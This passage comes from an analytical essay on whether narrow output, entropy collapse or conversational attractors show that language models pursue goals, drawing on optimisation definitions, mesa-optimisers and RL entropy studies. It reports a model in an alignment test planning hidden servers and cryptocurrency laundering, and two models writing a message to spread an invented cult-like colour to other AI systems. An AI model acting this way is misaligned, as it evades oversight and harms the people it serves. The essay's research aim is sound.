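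| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it has no tendency to return to its old orbit |
| Tree in fertile soil | Yes | It keeps growing towards full size after losing branches, or even its trunk |
| Capped bottle of water | No | The water only stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside would not go back in |
| The universe running down | No, or extremely weakly | Nearly all possible configurations are already in the target set |

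Flint also considers a person who is earning money and needs their liver to do so. The person and the economy together are an optimising system, but he thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He applies the same reasoning to the tree, since no part of it optimises another part.

For a language model, the system has to include the text. Flint's example of an AI system that does not optimise is a network that identifies faces by passing an image through its layers once. Predicting a single token is similar. But sampling a whole answer happens over time, and a researcher can disturb the process. The possible openings and edits then correspond to positions in the valley.

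On this reading, the over-optimised sentiment model was an optimising system, because every prompt people tried led to a wedding. So was text-davinci-002 on the bugs question, within limits, but the edit that led it to answer that bugs are probably real pushed it out of the basin. A model does not qualify, however high the probability it assigns to each next word, if one edit can permanently change its answer. Such a model is like the satellite, which is highly predictable but does not return to its orbit after being disturbed.

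Flint's definition is therefore harder to satisfy than a low-entropy test, but the jammed printer still satisfies it in a small way. It prints number 612 whichever document someone requests, even if they change the request halfway through. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Widening the variable's range enlarges the basin without limit while the target stays the same size, so the program can look as powerful as we like. Another reader showed that the choice of target matters too. Atmospheric drag brings a satellite down, so the satellite is an optimising system after all if the target is "wreckage on the ground". Choosing the target after seeing the outcome is as tempting here as choosing the ranking was under Yudkowsky's measure.

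Flint handles such cases by treating optimisation as a matter of degree. He measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The printer absorbs one kind. The ball alone absorbs pushes, and the ball with the robot also gets past barriers. For the wedding model, a barrier would be an opening that leaves no believable route to a wedding. We can't tell from the single section break that janus described how many such barriers the model could get past.

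Flint also measures retargetability, which is whether a tiny change could give a system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it put a vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place. He suggests that retargetability may point towards something like an agent. The wedding model would be retargetable if a small change to the network made every story end at a funeral, just as persistently. That would be striking, but retargetability alone can't be enough to show agency, because if the printer's fault is a wrong number stored in its memory, changing that number to 613 retargets the printer too.

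By Flint's own account, even if a language model clearly passed the test for optimisation, that would not show that it has a goal. He places optimising systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, and the tree is his example of a system that optimises without being such an agent. *Defining optimization* similarly counts simple systems with attractors as optimisers but focuses on the narrower class of agents. A later reviewer thought Flint's essay left out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without learning as a criterion, the reviewer argued, the study of dangerous optimisers would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming.

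### Being optimised and optimising

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had already argued against judging whether a system is an optimiser by its results. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticises definitions on which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than no cap or a loose one would. Filan thinks it is absurd to conclude that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. The cap is a rigid object designed by somebody who wanted to keep the water in.

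He conceded that the cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". He was uneasy with that defence, since it would also disqualify a system that optimises badly in complicated ways but is easy to predict from its source code. His second counterexample was his liver, which is too complicated to be dismissed in the same way. His bank balance would be much lower without it, but it isn't trying to make him money. Flint avoids calling either one an optimiser, because he excludes the cap and declines to answer the question about the liver.

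*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, showed that such definitions also fail in the other direction. Filan imagines playing Go, thinking hard about how to win, while a famous master stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or plays badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, though he is clearly trying to win. Similarly, suppose a language model planned to end with a wedding each time, and an editor stood ready to rewrite any other ending as a wedding. Removing the model would leave just as many weddings, so by this comparison it would have done no optimising. Filan thought Flint's definition handles the Go player correctly.

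Filan wanted a definition based on the algorithm a system runs, so that a person could tell whether it was an optimiser by inspecting it, without having to run a dangerous one. Hubinger and colleagues took up the example and gave such a definition. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A human designer optimised the bottle cap by searching through possible tools, but the cap does no optimising itself. Similarly, training optimises every neural network, but only some networks, if any, are themselves optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers, "mesa" being the Greek counterpart of "meta".

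In the wedding case, OpenAI's training algorithm was a search with an explicit objective, the reward model's score. The finished model may itself search for routes to a wedding, or it may hold only the results of the training search. It would score 10 bits a story in either case.

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't separate these cases, and he didn't design it to. He called a Toyota Corolla an optimised object because it is useful to people. He also observed that programming Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a one-time effort, but the program still had to optimise each game. At 10 bits per story, a thousand stories from the wedding model come to 10,000 bits. But if the model only repeats what training found, the optimisation was done once, and the total is large only because people ran the model many times.

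Flint, by contrast, separates a system's present behaviour from its history. He asks whether natural selection might be the real optimiser of the tree, and answers that it may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth. By the same reasoning, tuning may explain why a model returns to weddings, but the tendency now belongs to the model and its text. Hubinger and colleagues don't count plants as optimisers, because plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, without trying to achieve anything. The two accounts agree about how trees grow but use "optimisation" differently. A collapsed model could likewise be an optimising system in Flint's sense and merely optimised in theirs, so the meaning of "optimisation" changes partway through the argument from narrowing to goals.

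We can test which part of the system the tendency comes from. *Optimizer*, another page of the same wiki, suggests comparing two states that differ in only one region. If one state leads to the target and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. We could keep the prompt and the sampling method but replace the tuned weights with the base model's. If the weddings stopped, that would show that the tuned weights are responsible, much as replacing a stuck roller would show what was wrong with the printer. It wouldn't show whether those weights hold a search or the result of an earlier one.

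A commenter on Filan's post proposed keeping the original definition and saying that the cap is "downstream from an optimiser". Filan objected that, by the commenter's definition, natural selection would be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced the definition he had asked for, which would be based on a system's mechanism and avoid his counterexamples.

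Hubinger and colleagues, who define optimisation by internal search, assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people use "optimisation" for both selection and control. Selection tries out options and keeps the best, as a training algorithm does, while control steers a single course as it unfolds, as a guided missile does. The post notes that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately restricted themselves to selection. A model that tracked how far its story was from a wedding and adjusted each sentence to bring one closer, without comparing alternative endings, would be steering but would not be an optimiser under their definition.

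## Whether output entropy tracks the pursuit of outcomes

The suspicion in 2022 was that narrow output might indicate a goal. That inference would be reliable only if entropy fell when a system pursued an outcome and stayed high when it didn't, and neither is true in general.

### Eight routes to one hospital

Suppose a courier takes a parcel to a hospital every day, and eight equally good routes lead there. If the courier picks a route at random, the choice has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy. The destination has none, because the parcel always reaches the hospital.

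Suppose a visitor to a fair always drops a ball into the same slot of a machine, and the pins inside knock it into one of eight trays with equal probability. The visitor's action has zero entropy and the result has 3 bits. These entropies are the same whether the visitor badly wants the ball to land in the third tray or does not care where it lands.

If roadworks close one of the courier's eight routes, the entropy of the choice falls to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If only one route stays open, the entropy falls to zero, but the courier is no more determined to reach the hospital than before. When an agent chooses evenly among the ways of succeeding, the entropy of its actions measures the number of ways.

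Gwern used chess to make this point when replying to Conjecture's finding that tuned models did not consistently have lower token entropy. A grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many equally good winning moves at every turn. In a difficult position with only one winning move, the same player with the same aim would have no choice. Gwern then applied the argument to the wedding stories. Word by word, the over-optimised model might be about as uncertain as any other model, or more so if it filled the story with odd events on the way to the wedding. A graph of its token entropy would then not distinguish it from the others, even though all its stories ended in a wedding.

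Measuring outcome entropy instead would reveal the weddings, but it would not show that the model was aiming for them. If every street in a town ended at the hospital, someone wandering at random would arrive as reliably as a courier headed there. A courier who wanted to reach the hospital but often got lost would have high outcome entropy.

When a model only writes text and the outcome is how a story ends, the text determines the outcome, so outcome entropy can't exceed the entropy of the whole text. Outcome entropy can exceed the entropy of the model's actions only when something outside the model, such as a user, a website or an opponent, also affects the result. For example, if a tuned model always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, its action entropy is zero, but the result has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of entropy because a win, a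 draw and a loss are equally likely.

### Agents rewarded for staying random

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, developers deliberately train an agent to pursue a reward while keeping its behaviour varied. They add the entropy of the policy to the reward at each step:

J(π) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)) ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s, H is the entropy of the policy's choice in s, and α is the weight on the entropy. According to *CE-GPPO* (2025), a larger α encourages exploration and a smaller one makes the agent rely more on what it has already learned.

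For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α), which is also the optimum under a KL penalty when the reference distribution is uniform. Suppose eight of the courier's sixteen routes reach the hospital and earn a reward of 1, while the other eight earn nothing. With α at 0.1, the best policy misses the hospital about once in 22,000 deliveries and still has about 3 bits of entropy. With α at 1, it reaches the hospital only 73% of the time and has 3.84 bits. Without the entropy term, always taking the same good route would be as good as switching among the good routes.

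The courier with α at 0.1 is a very clear case of goal-directed training, since its reward depends only on reaching the hospital. Yet its choices are as random as they can be without losing many parcels. This randomness is useful because an agent that has kept using all eight routes has alternatives when one closes.

In a review, Taricco points out that entropy terms serve different purposes in different settings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they encourage exploration. In imitation learning, where an agent learns a behaviour from an expert's examples, they determine which behaviour it adopts when several fit those examples. We can therefore infer little from a policy's entropy unless we know how its developers trained it.

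### Narrow output with no evident aim

Low entropy without any apparent pursuit of an outcome is easy to find in base models. GPT-2's loops are an early example. Some of davinci's versions of the LaMDA attorney's story also got stuck in a quarrel about the status quo, repeating the same few lines indefinitely, and this happened more often with the base model than with the tuned ones. The next words in such a loop are nearly certain, yet we can't identify anything the repetition achieves. It also fails by the standard the model was trained on, since people rarely write stories like that.

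Different tuned models can also be narrow in the same way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model at temperature 1. The main results cover 25 models. The researchers scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, using numerical representations like those Karouzos and colleagues used. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

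The average similarity between answers from different models was also high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own style.

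When models from separate companies write similar phone-case advertisements, shared causes are a simpler explanation than the companies having independently produced models with the same aims for those advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the developers may use overlapping data, or that text written by some models has entered the training data of others. They did not test these ideas, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining, tuning or something else.

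Convergence between models would not by itself rule out goals. Two strong chess programs from different companies will choose the same move when only one move wins, and chatbots might similarly converge because developers trained them all to please similar people. But the task of describing a phone case does not force every model towards the same phrase. Such a description has many good versions, and when Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare two answers to the same request, the raters often disagreed about which was better.

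#### How large the effect is

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that the similarity scores make the effect look larger than it is. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these score close to zero because they share neither subject nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

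Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' finding that when models wrote a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They sampled 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer comparisons. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors, or about 0.9 bits of entropy.

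The last figure is an outcome entropy, since it is calculated over ideas, regardless of wording. The models did concentrate heavily on one idea, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Neither group collected answers from people, so we can't tell how much of the concentration is peculiar to language models. "Time is a river" is an old cliché, so an accurate predictor of human writing should favour it too.

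### Entropy during training for reasoning

If entropy tracks the pursuit of outcomes, the effect should be visible when developers train a model for an outcome that anyone can check. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, using maths and programming problems whose answers software can verify. They started from 11 base models in four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and by default used no KL penalty.

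Entropy and accuracy moved together closely. Token entropy fell steeply at the start of training and kept declining towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. The researchers fitted the relationship with a simple formula:

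R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on the test problems, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and set of training data. If H is in nats, exp(H) is the branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Accuracy therefore rises linearly as the branching factor falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues used this fit to predict the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models from the first 36 steps of training, with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points on maths and 1.9 on programming.

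The explanation for these results doesn't require low entropy to be part of succeeding, although on these results alone, a model's loss of entropy would be a good guide to how well it had learned to achieve the outcome.

#### Why success usually lowers entropy

Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. If the common answer is correct, training might raise its probability to 95%, which would lower the entropy to 0.29 bits. If the rare answer is correct, training might raise its probability to 20%, which would increase the entropy to 0.72 bits. The model becomes more accurate in both cases.

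Cui and colleagues derived the general rule. After a small training step, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p(x), Δz(x) )

where p(x) is the probability of an option, Δz(x) is the change in its score before the softmax, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the options that gain are mostly those that were already likely. In their experiments it stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier problems. Entropy fell because the base models' favourite answers were already more likely than others to be right, and training reinforced them.

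Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines clipping, a common technique that limits how far a single update can move the probability of an answer. Its proof covers the case where rewards are random, so no answer is really better than another. Under certain conditions, limiting updates for answers that scored badly raises entropy, and limiting updates for answers that scored well lowers it. A fall in entropy may therefore reflect a training setting.

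#### Whether the collapse helped

Most of the improvement came with the rapid loss of entropy, which also seems to have stopped further improvement. These algorithms explore by sampling, so a model that always gives the same answer never discovers a better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Training makes a successful answer more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, which makes the same answer even more likely.

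Cui and colleagues tested whether keeping entropy up would improve accuracy. They found that a very small share of tokens accounted for much of the drop in entropy, and limited the training updates on those tokens only. Entropy then stayed more than ten times higher than the level at which it settled in ordinary training. The higher-entropy models were also more accurate. With 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven maths tests was 40.6%, compared with 38.6% after ordinary training. With 32 billion, it was 52.2%, compared with 45.8%.

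Higher entropy was not always better. Adding an entropy term to the objective kept entropy steady at one setting but did not improve accuracy, and at a larger setting entropy grew out of control. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) likewise describes how a model with too little entropy settles early on a mediocre method, while one with too much can't learn which of its choices earned the reward.

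Low entropy can also make a model's confidence misleading. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the models that lost the most entropy were also the worst calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched their success rates least well. They had become more confident than their results justified, whereas a goal-directed agent should be confident in an action because it works.

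The formula does not hold in every case. Cui and colleagues mention that other researchers saw different patterns when they used other models or trained on answers the model had not generated itself. The harm from low entropy also depends on how these algorithms explore. An agent that explored by forming hypotheses and choosing the most informative test could keep learning even if all its actions were predictable.

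### Varied reasoning that ignores the problem

High entropy can accompany a failure as well as a reliable result like the courier's. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on tasks that mostly take several turns, such as shopping on a simulated website, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The model writes some reasoning before each action. Most experiments used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained for up to 400 rounds of 128 attempts each.

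The researchers split the entropy of the reasoning into two parts, using the same identity that separates uncertainty about the speaker from other uncertainty:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Z is the model's reasoning, and X is everything the model has seen before it starts writing that reasoning. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies when the model faces the same situation repeatedly. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much one can learn about the situation from the reasoning.

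Suppose there are eight equally likely puzzles. The table gives an example of each combination that Wang and colleagues distinguish, with the entropies in bits.

| What the model writes | Variation on one puzzle, H(Z given X) | Dependence on the puzzle, I(X; Z) | Name in *RAGEN-2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that fits the puzzle, in one of eight wordings | 3 | 3 | Diverse reasoning |
| One of eight stock passages at random, whatever the puzzle | 3 | 0 | Template collapse |
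| The one passage that fits the puzzle | 0 | 3 | Compressed reasoning |
| The same passage every time | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

The usual entropy measurements capture only the first column of numbers, so they can't distinguish the top two rows from each other. They also can't distinguish the bottom two, even though a model that always finds the right passage behaves very differently from one that repeats itself regardless.

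To estimate how much the reasoning depended on the prompt, Wang and colleagues computed the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in a batch, then checked whether the prompt that produced it gave it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that didn't depend on the prompt would pass this check 1.56% of the time. During ordinary training, the dependence declined before the success rate did, while entropy remained high, so the models were producing fluent, varied text that was less and less related to the puzzle.

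Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of dependence correlated only moderately with success at the task (+0.39). Entropy was almost useless as a guide to success, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

The researchers' explanation is that when every attempt at a prompt earns nearly the same reward, the model gets almost no information about which reasoning worked. The KL penalty and entropy bonus still apply, and they push the model in the same direction whatever the prompt. An entropy bonus meant to preserve useful alternatives can then preserve a variety of irrelevant ones.

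To test this, they sorted the Sokoban prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts and trained a separate model on each quarter.

| Variation in reward | Success rate | Dependence on the input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The runs from the highest and lowest quarters ended with similar entropy, but one solved almost twice as many puzzles as the other. Training only on prompts with enough variation in reward also raised the average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% in the main set-up. Template collapse therefore appears to go with worse performance, although dependence doesn't always track performance either. In another Sokoban comparison, a run with a dependence of 0.20 solved 16.8% of the puzzles, while one with 0.83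 solved 12.9%.

Dependence on the input tells us more about goals than entropy does, because an agent pursuing an outcome has to respond to its circumstances. But Wang and colleagues measured the written reasoning and excluded the action that followed it, and a model could write boilerplate and still choose a sensible move. Dependence doesn't prove that a system has a goal either, since the replies in a table with a different fixed reply for each question depend entirely on the question.

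### Whether tuning adds planning

Even if entropy is a poor guide to goals in general, the outputs of tuned models might still narrow because the models plan. Gwern and Christiano's exchange about rhyme concerned this possibility. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it could write long stretches of flawless rhyming verse, which earlier models could hardly do. Jan Leike said he knew of no special work on rhyme at OpenAI.

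After reading many of ChatGPT's poems, Gwern concluded that it had learned only one way to write them. It produced cheerful, regular four-line stanzas with end rhymes, even when told not to. In an experiment Gwern cited, researchers showed GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who is known for not rhyming, but only about a quarter of their imitations departed from the rhymed style. ChatGPT also seemed to have little understanding of how words sound, since it gave Gwern six different explanations of a simple pun, all wrong.

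Gwern thought that most raters prefer rhyme and find it easy to judge, but that the reward model can recognise only the rhymes its base model had memorised. On this account, ChatGPT learned to use only rhymes it knew, so that it never had to complete an unfamiliar one. This resembles Li and colleagues' idea that an agent limits its own randomness so that it can rely on what comes next. Gwern suspected extra planning because the verses seemed too good for a model that ended one line with any plausible word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the next.

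Christiano suggested instead that a base model foresees the same continuations, and that tuning only gives them more weight. The base model raises their probability only slightly, because most real text goes somewhere else. Suppose both models foresee a line that ends in a good rhyme. The base model might give it a probability of 5%, because the poem could also stop or a critic's commentary could begin, while the tuned model might give it 95%. The tuned model's output would be much narrower, although both models had looked equally far ahead.

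Christiano thought that researchers could test this through OpenAI's public interface. Gwern doubted that output probabilities could settle the question. He also thought that exploring alternatives to the chosen line would not help much, because training had never prepared the model for positions it would not have reached by itself. He suggested looking inside the models instead.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activations already contained features, or recognisable patterns, for the words "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".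 When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", and the earlier words changed to lead up to it.

This finding supports Gwern's belief that a tuned model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because Christiano also assumed that models look ahead. He claimed that base models do so just as much, and a study of one tuned model can't test that. To test that, someone would have to run the same experiment on a model before and after tuning and compare how far ahead the rhyme appears and how strongly it affects the line.

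The experiment also gives no reason to connect planning with low entropy. The model represented two candidate endings at the start of the line, so it was planning without having settled on one. Base models would also benefit from planning rhymes, because human poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line, and predicting their words accurately requires anticipating where the line is going.

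## Whether settling into an attractor is steering towards it

When two copies of a model talk to each other for thirty turns, with no user to bring them back to a task, the conversation often ends in the same strange state however it began. Some people suspect that the models are steering towards that state. An attractor alone doesn't justify the suspicion, since a marble also settles at the bottom of a bowl without steering there. Steering would mean that the model chooses its replies because of where they lead, and would choose different ones if they led somewhere else.

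### The bliss state in Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. While studying whether Claude Opus 4 might have welfare, Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of it and gave them minimal direction, with openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and then their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis and nearly empty messages. Anthropic gives no percentage for this spiritual stage.

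The researchers also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use was less uniform, with the most common emoji appearing in 65.5% of the conversations. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total. That conversation resembles the loops GPT-2 fell into, where each repetition made another more likely.

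The model also entered the bliss state in automated alignment tests, even when an auditor gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one test, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Early on, the model planned hidden servers and ways to launder cryptocurrency, but by the end it was writing single characters and short Zen phrases. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this and had seen no other state recur in a comparable way.

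In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview in the magazine Asterisk, two of the researchers, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, said that bliss was the default outcome when nobody steered the conversation elsewhere. Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, had written prompts meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecies he had seen in other people's Claude conversations online. He got almost none, and the bliss state kept appearing. But he said that a prompt can steer the models away from it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Fish, Anthropic's researcher on model welfare, reports that the state appeared even in some conversations that began as adversarial. The models therefore reach the state from many starting points, but not all.

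Later Claude models seem to end up in different states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* and *Section 7*, two pages of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), summarise a similar experiment with seven models. Each model again had 200 conversations of 30 turns.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
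| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (roughly, whether its words are a performance) | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The share for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than in 2025, probably because the newer count gave each conversation a single main topic. Of the Mythos Preview conversations, 55% ended in coherent loops of comments about the conversation itself, instead of in emojis or bliss. The models still talk mostly about themselves, but the end state has changed. We can't tell which change in training was responsible. Bowman warned in a comparison of earlier Claude models that they differ in pretraining data and in several parts of fine-tuning at once.

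### Other models and other end states

In early 2026 a researcher tried the experiment on models from several companies, with 30-turn conversations that each began with one of five open-ended invitations. Both sides were told only to be a helpful assistant. Most of the leading models ended in roughly the same way whichever opening they were given, but the ending differed between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began to build things, such as procedures and checklists with version numbers, and kept refining them. xAI's Grok drifted into excited near-nonsense. One model moved from talk about being an AI to increasingly grand metaphors, and then to goodbyes, which took up 30 to 50% of the turns and shrank from paragraphs to single words to punctuation marks.

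Five conversations per model is a small sample, but the researcher also disturbed some of them. When asked in the opening to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 started normally, then compared how different gyms grade their routes and offered to write a script for settling arguments about grades. By the end, the two copies were passing the same two short sentences back and forth. In another conversation, the researcher prohibited frameworks, version numbers, decision trees and most of the model's other habits. That conversation began with a chat about days that feel full but unsatisfying. By turn 22 the model was offering an imaginary person a branching set of choices, and the last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

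GPT-5.2 found a way back to procedures although its instructions ruled out the usual ones, and this sort of persistence is what made janus's edited answers look purposeful. But the model would also do this if it treated every subject methodically, because banning particular formats doesn't change that habit. When the researcher combined the prohibitions with the topic of climbing, the two copies stayed on climbing for the whole conversation and worked out, move by move, why a climber's feet slip. This result fits a methodical habit better than steering towards procedures, because a model steering towards them would probably have left the topic, as it had done without the prohibitions.

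The researcher also ran the experiment on OLMo 3 checkpoints from different points in training. Partway through supervised fine-tuning, the two copies fell into exact two-message loops from every opening, repeating empty offers of help word for word. DPO made the conversations more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations turned into calm, minimal messages about being present. The finished OLMo models had no single characteristic end state. So the tightest attractor in the series appeared when the model had been trained only to imitate examples and not yet rewarded for outcomes.

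A conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok went further than the loops or the lists. The models invented a colour, swore an oath to it and wrote a message meant to spread it to other AI systems. Then Sonnet wrote that they were probably stuck in a pattern and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, but they kept exchanging nearly identical short messages about the colour being at rest. If Sonnet's suggestion is a sign of its goal, the conversation settled into the attractor despite that goal.

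### How far one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to quantify such states. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as free college or the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one side supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

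As in the earlier studies of output diversity, software represented the meaning of each message numerically, here as a point in a 384-dimensional space. The researchers then subtracted the average for each topic so that they could compare debates on different topics, such as zoos and taxes. If a model has an attractor, the endpoints of its debates (their last messages) should cluster in a region of their own.

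To test this, they calculated a separation score for each model:

S(A) = min over B of d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the spread of model A's endpoints, measured as their average squared distance from their centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, and the score uses the model B closest to A. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

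That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + ( W(B) + D² ) / W(A)

where D is the distance between the two centres. Nothing in the bracket can be negative, so the score can't fall below 1. If two models had exactly the same endpoints, D would be zero, the spreads would be equal and the score would be 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that: Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. In each case the nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints form a tight cluster. The centres of Grok's and Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer together than a typical Grok endpoint was to its own centre.

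A different test, the silhouette score, gives better support for the claim that endpoints depend on the model. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points lie closer to others with the same label than to the rest. In a two-dimensional version of the data, it was 0.066 when endpoints were labelled by model and −0.032 when they were labelled by topic, so the endpoints sort by model, but weakly. The regions were also similar when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, and a comparable pattern appeared when neither side had to support or oppose anything.

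An attractor should bring a model's debates on different topics closer together, but for five of the eight models they were further apart at the last turn than at the first. Claude Opus 4.5's debates spread out the most, by a factor of about 2.6, though they had only ten turns. Each model seems more likely to have a recognisable manner than a state that its conversations converge to.

#### Partnerward pull

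The debates between different models show how much each one changes to suit its partner. Let s_A be the endpoint that model A reaches when it debates itself, s_B the same for model B, and m the endpoint that A reaches when it debates B. The partnerward pull is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The dot product multiplies the two differences component by component and adds the results, which keeps only the part of A's movement that goes in B's direction. α is 0 if A ends where it normally does and 1 if it ends where B normally does. For example, if A normally ends at 0 on a line and B at 10, and A ends at 3 in their debate, A's α is 0.3.

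GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 0.266. GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from debates with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so it may reflect that pairing as much as the model. Claude Haiku's comes from five partners. Four of them moved much more towards Claude Haiku than it moved towards them, while it and the fifth, Qwen 3.5, moved towards each other about equally. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Claude Haiku than with copies of themselves.

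Unequal pull doesn't show that the stronger model is steering the weaker one, because α measures only how much a model changes in response to its partner. A program that read out the same prepared speeches in every debate would have an α of exactly 0, the most resistant score possible, and its partners might still drift towards its style. A model that was trying to persuade its partners would probably have to vary its approach from one to the next, and α does not count that as steering.

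### Small biases and repeated copying

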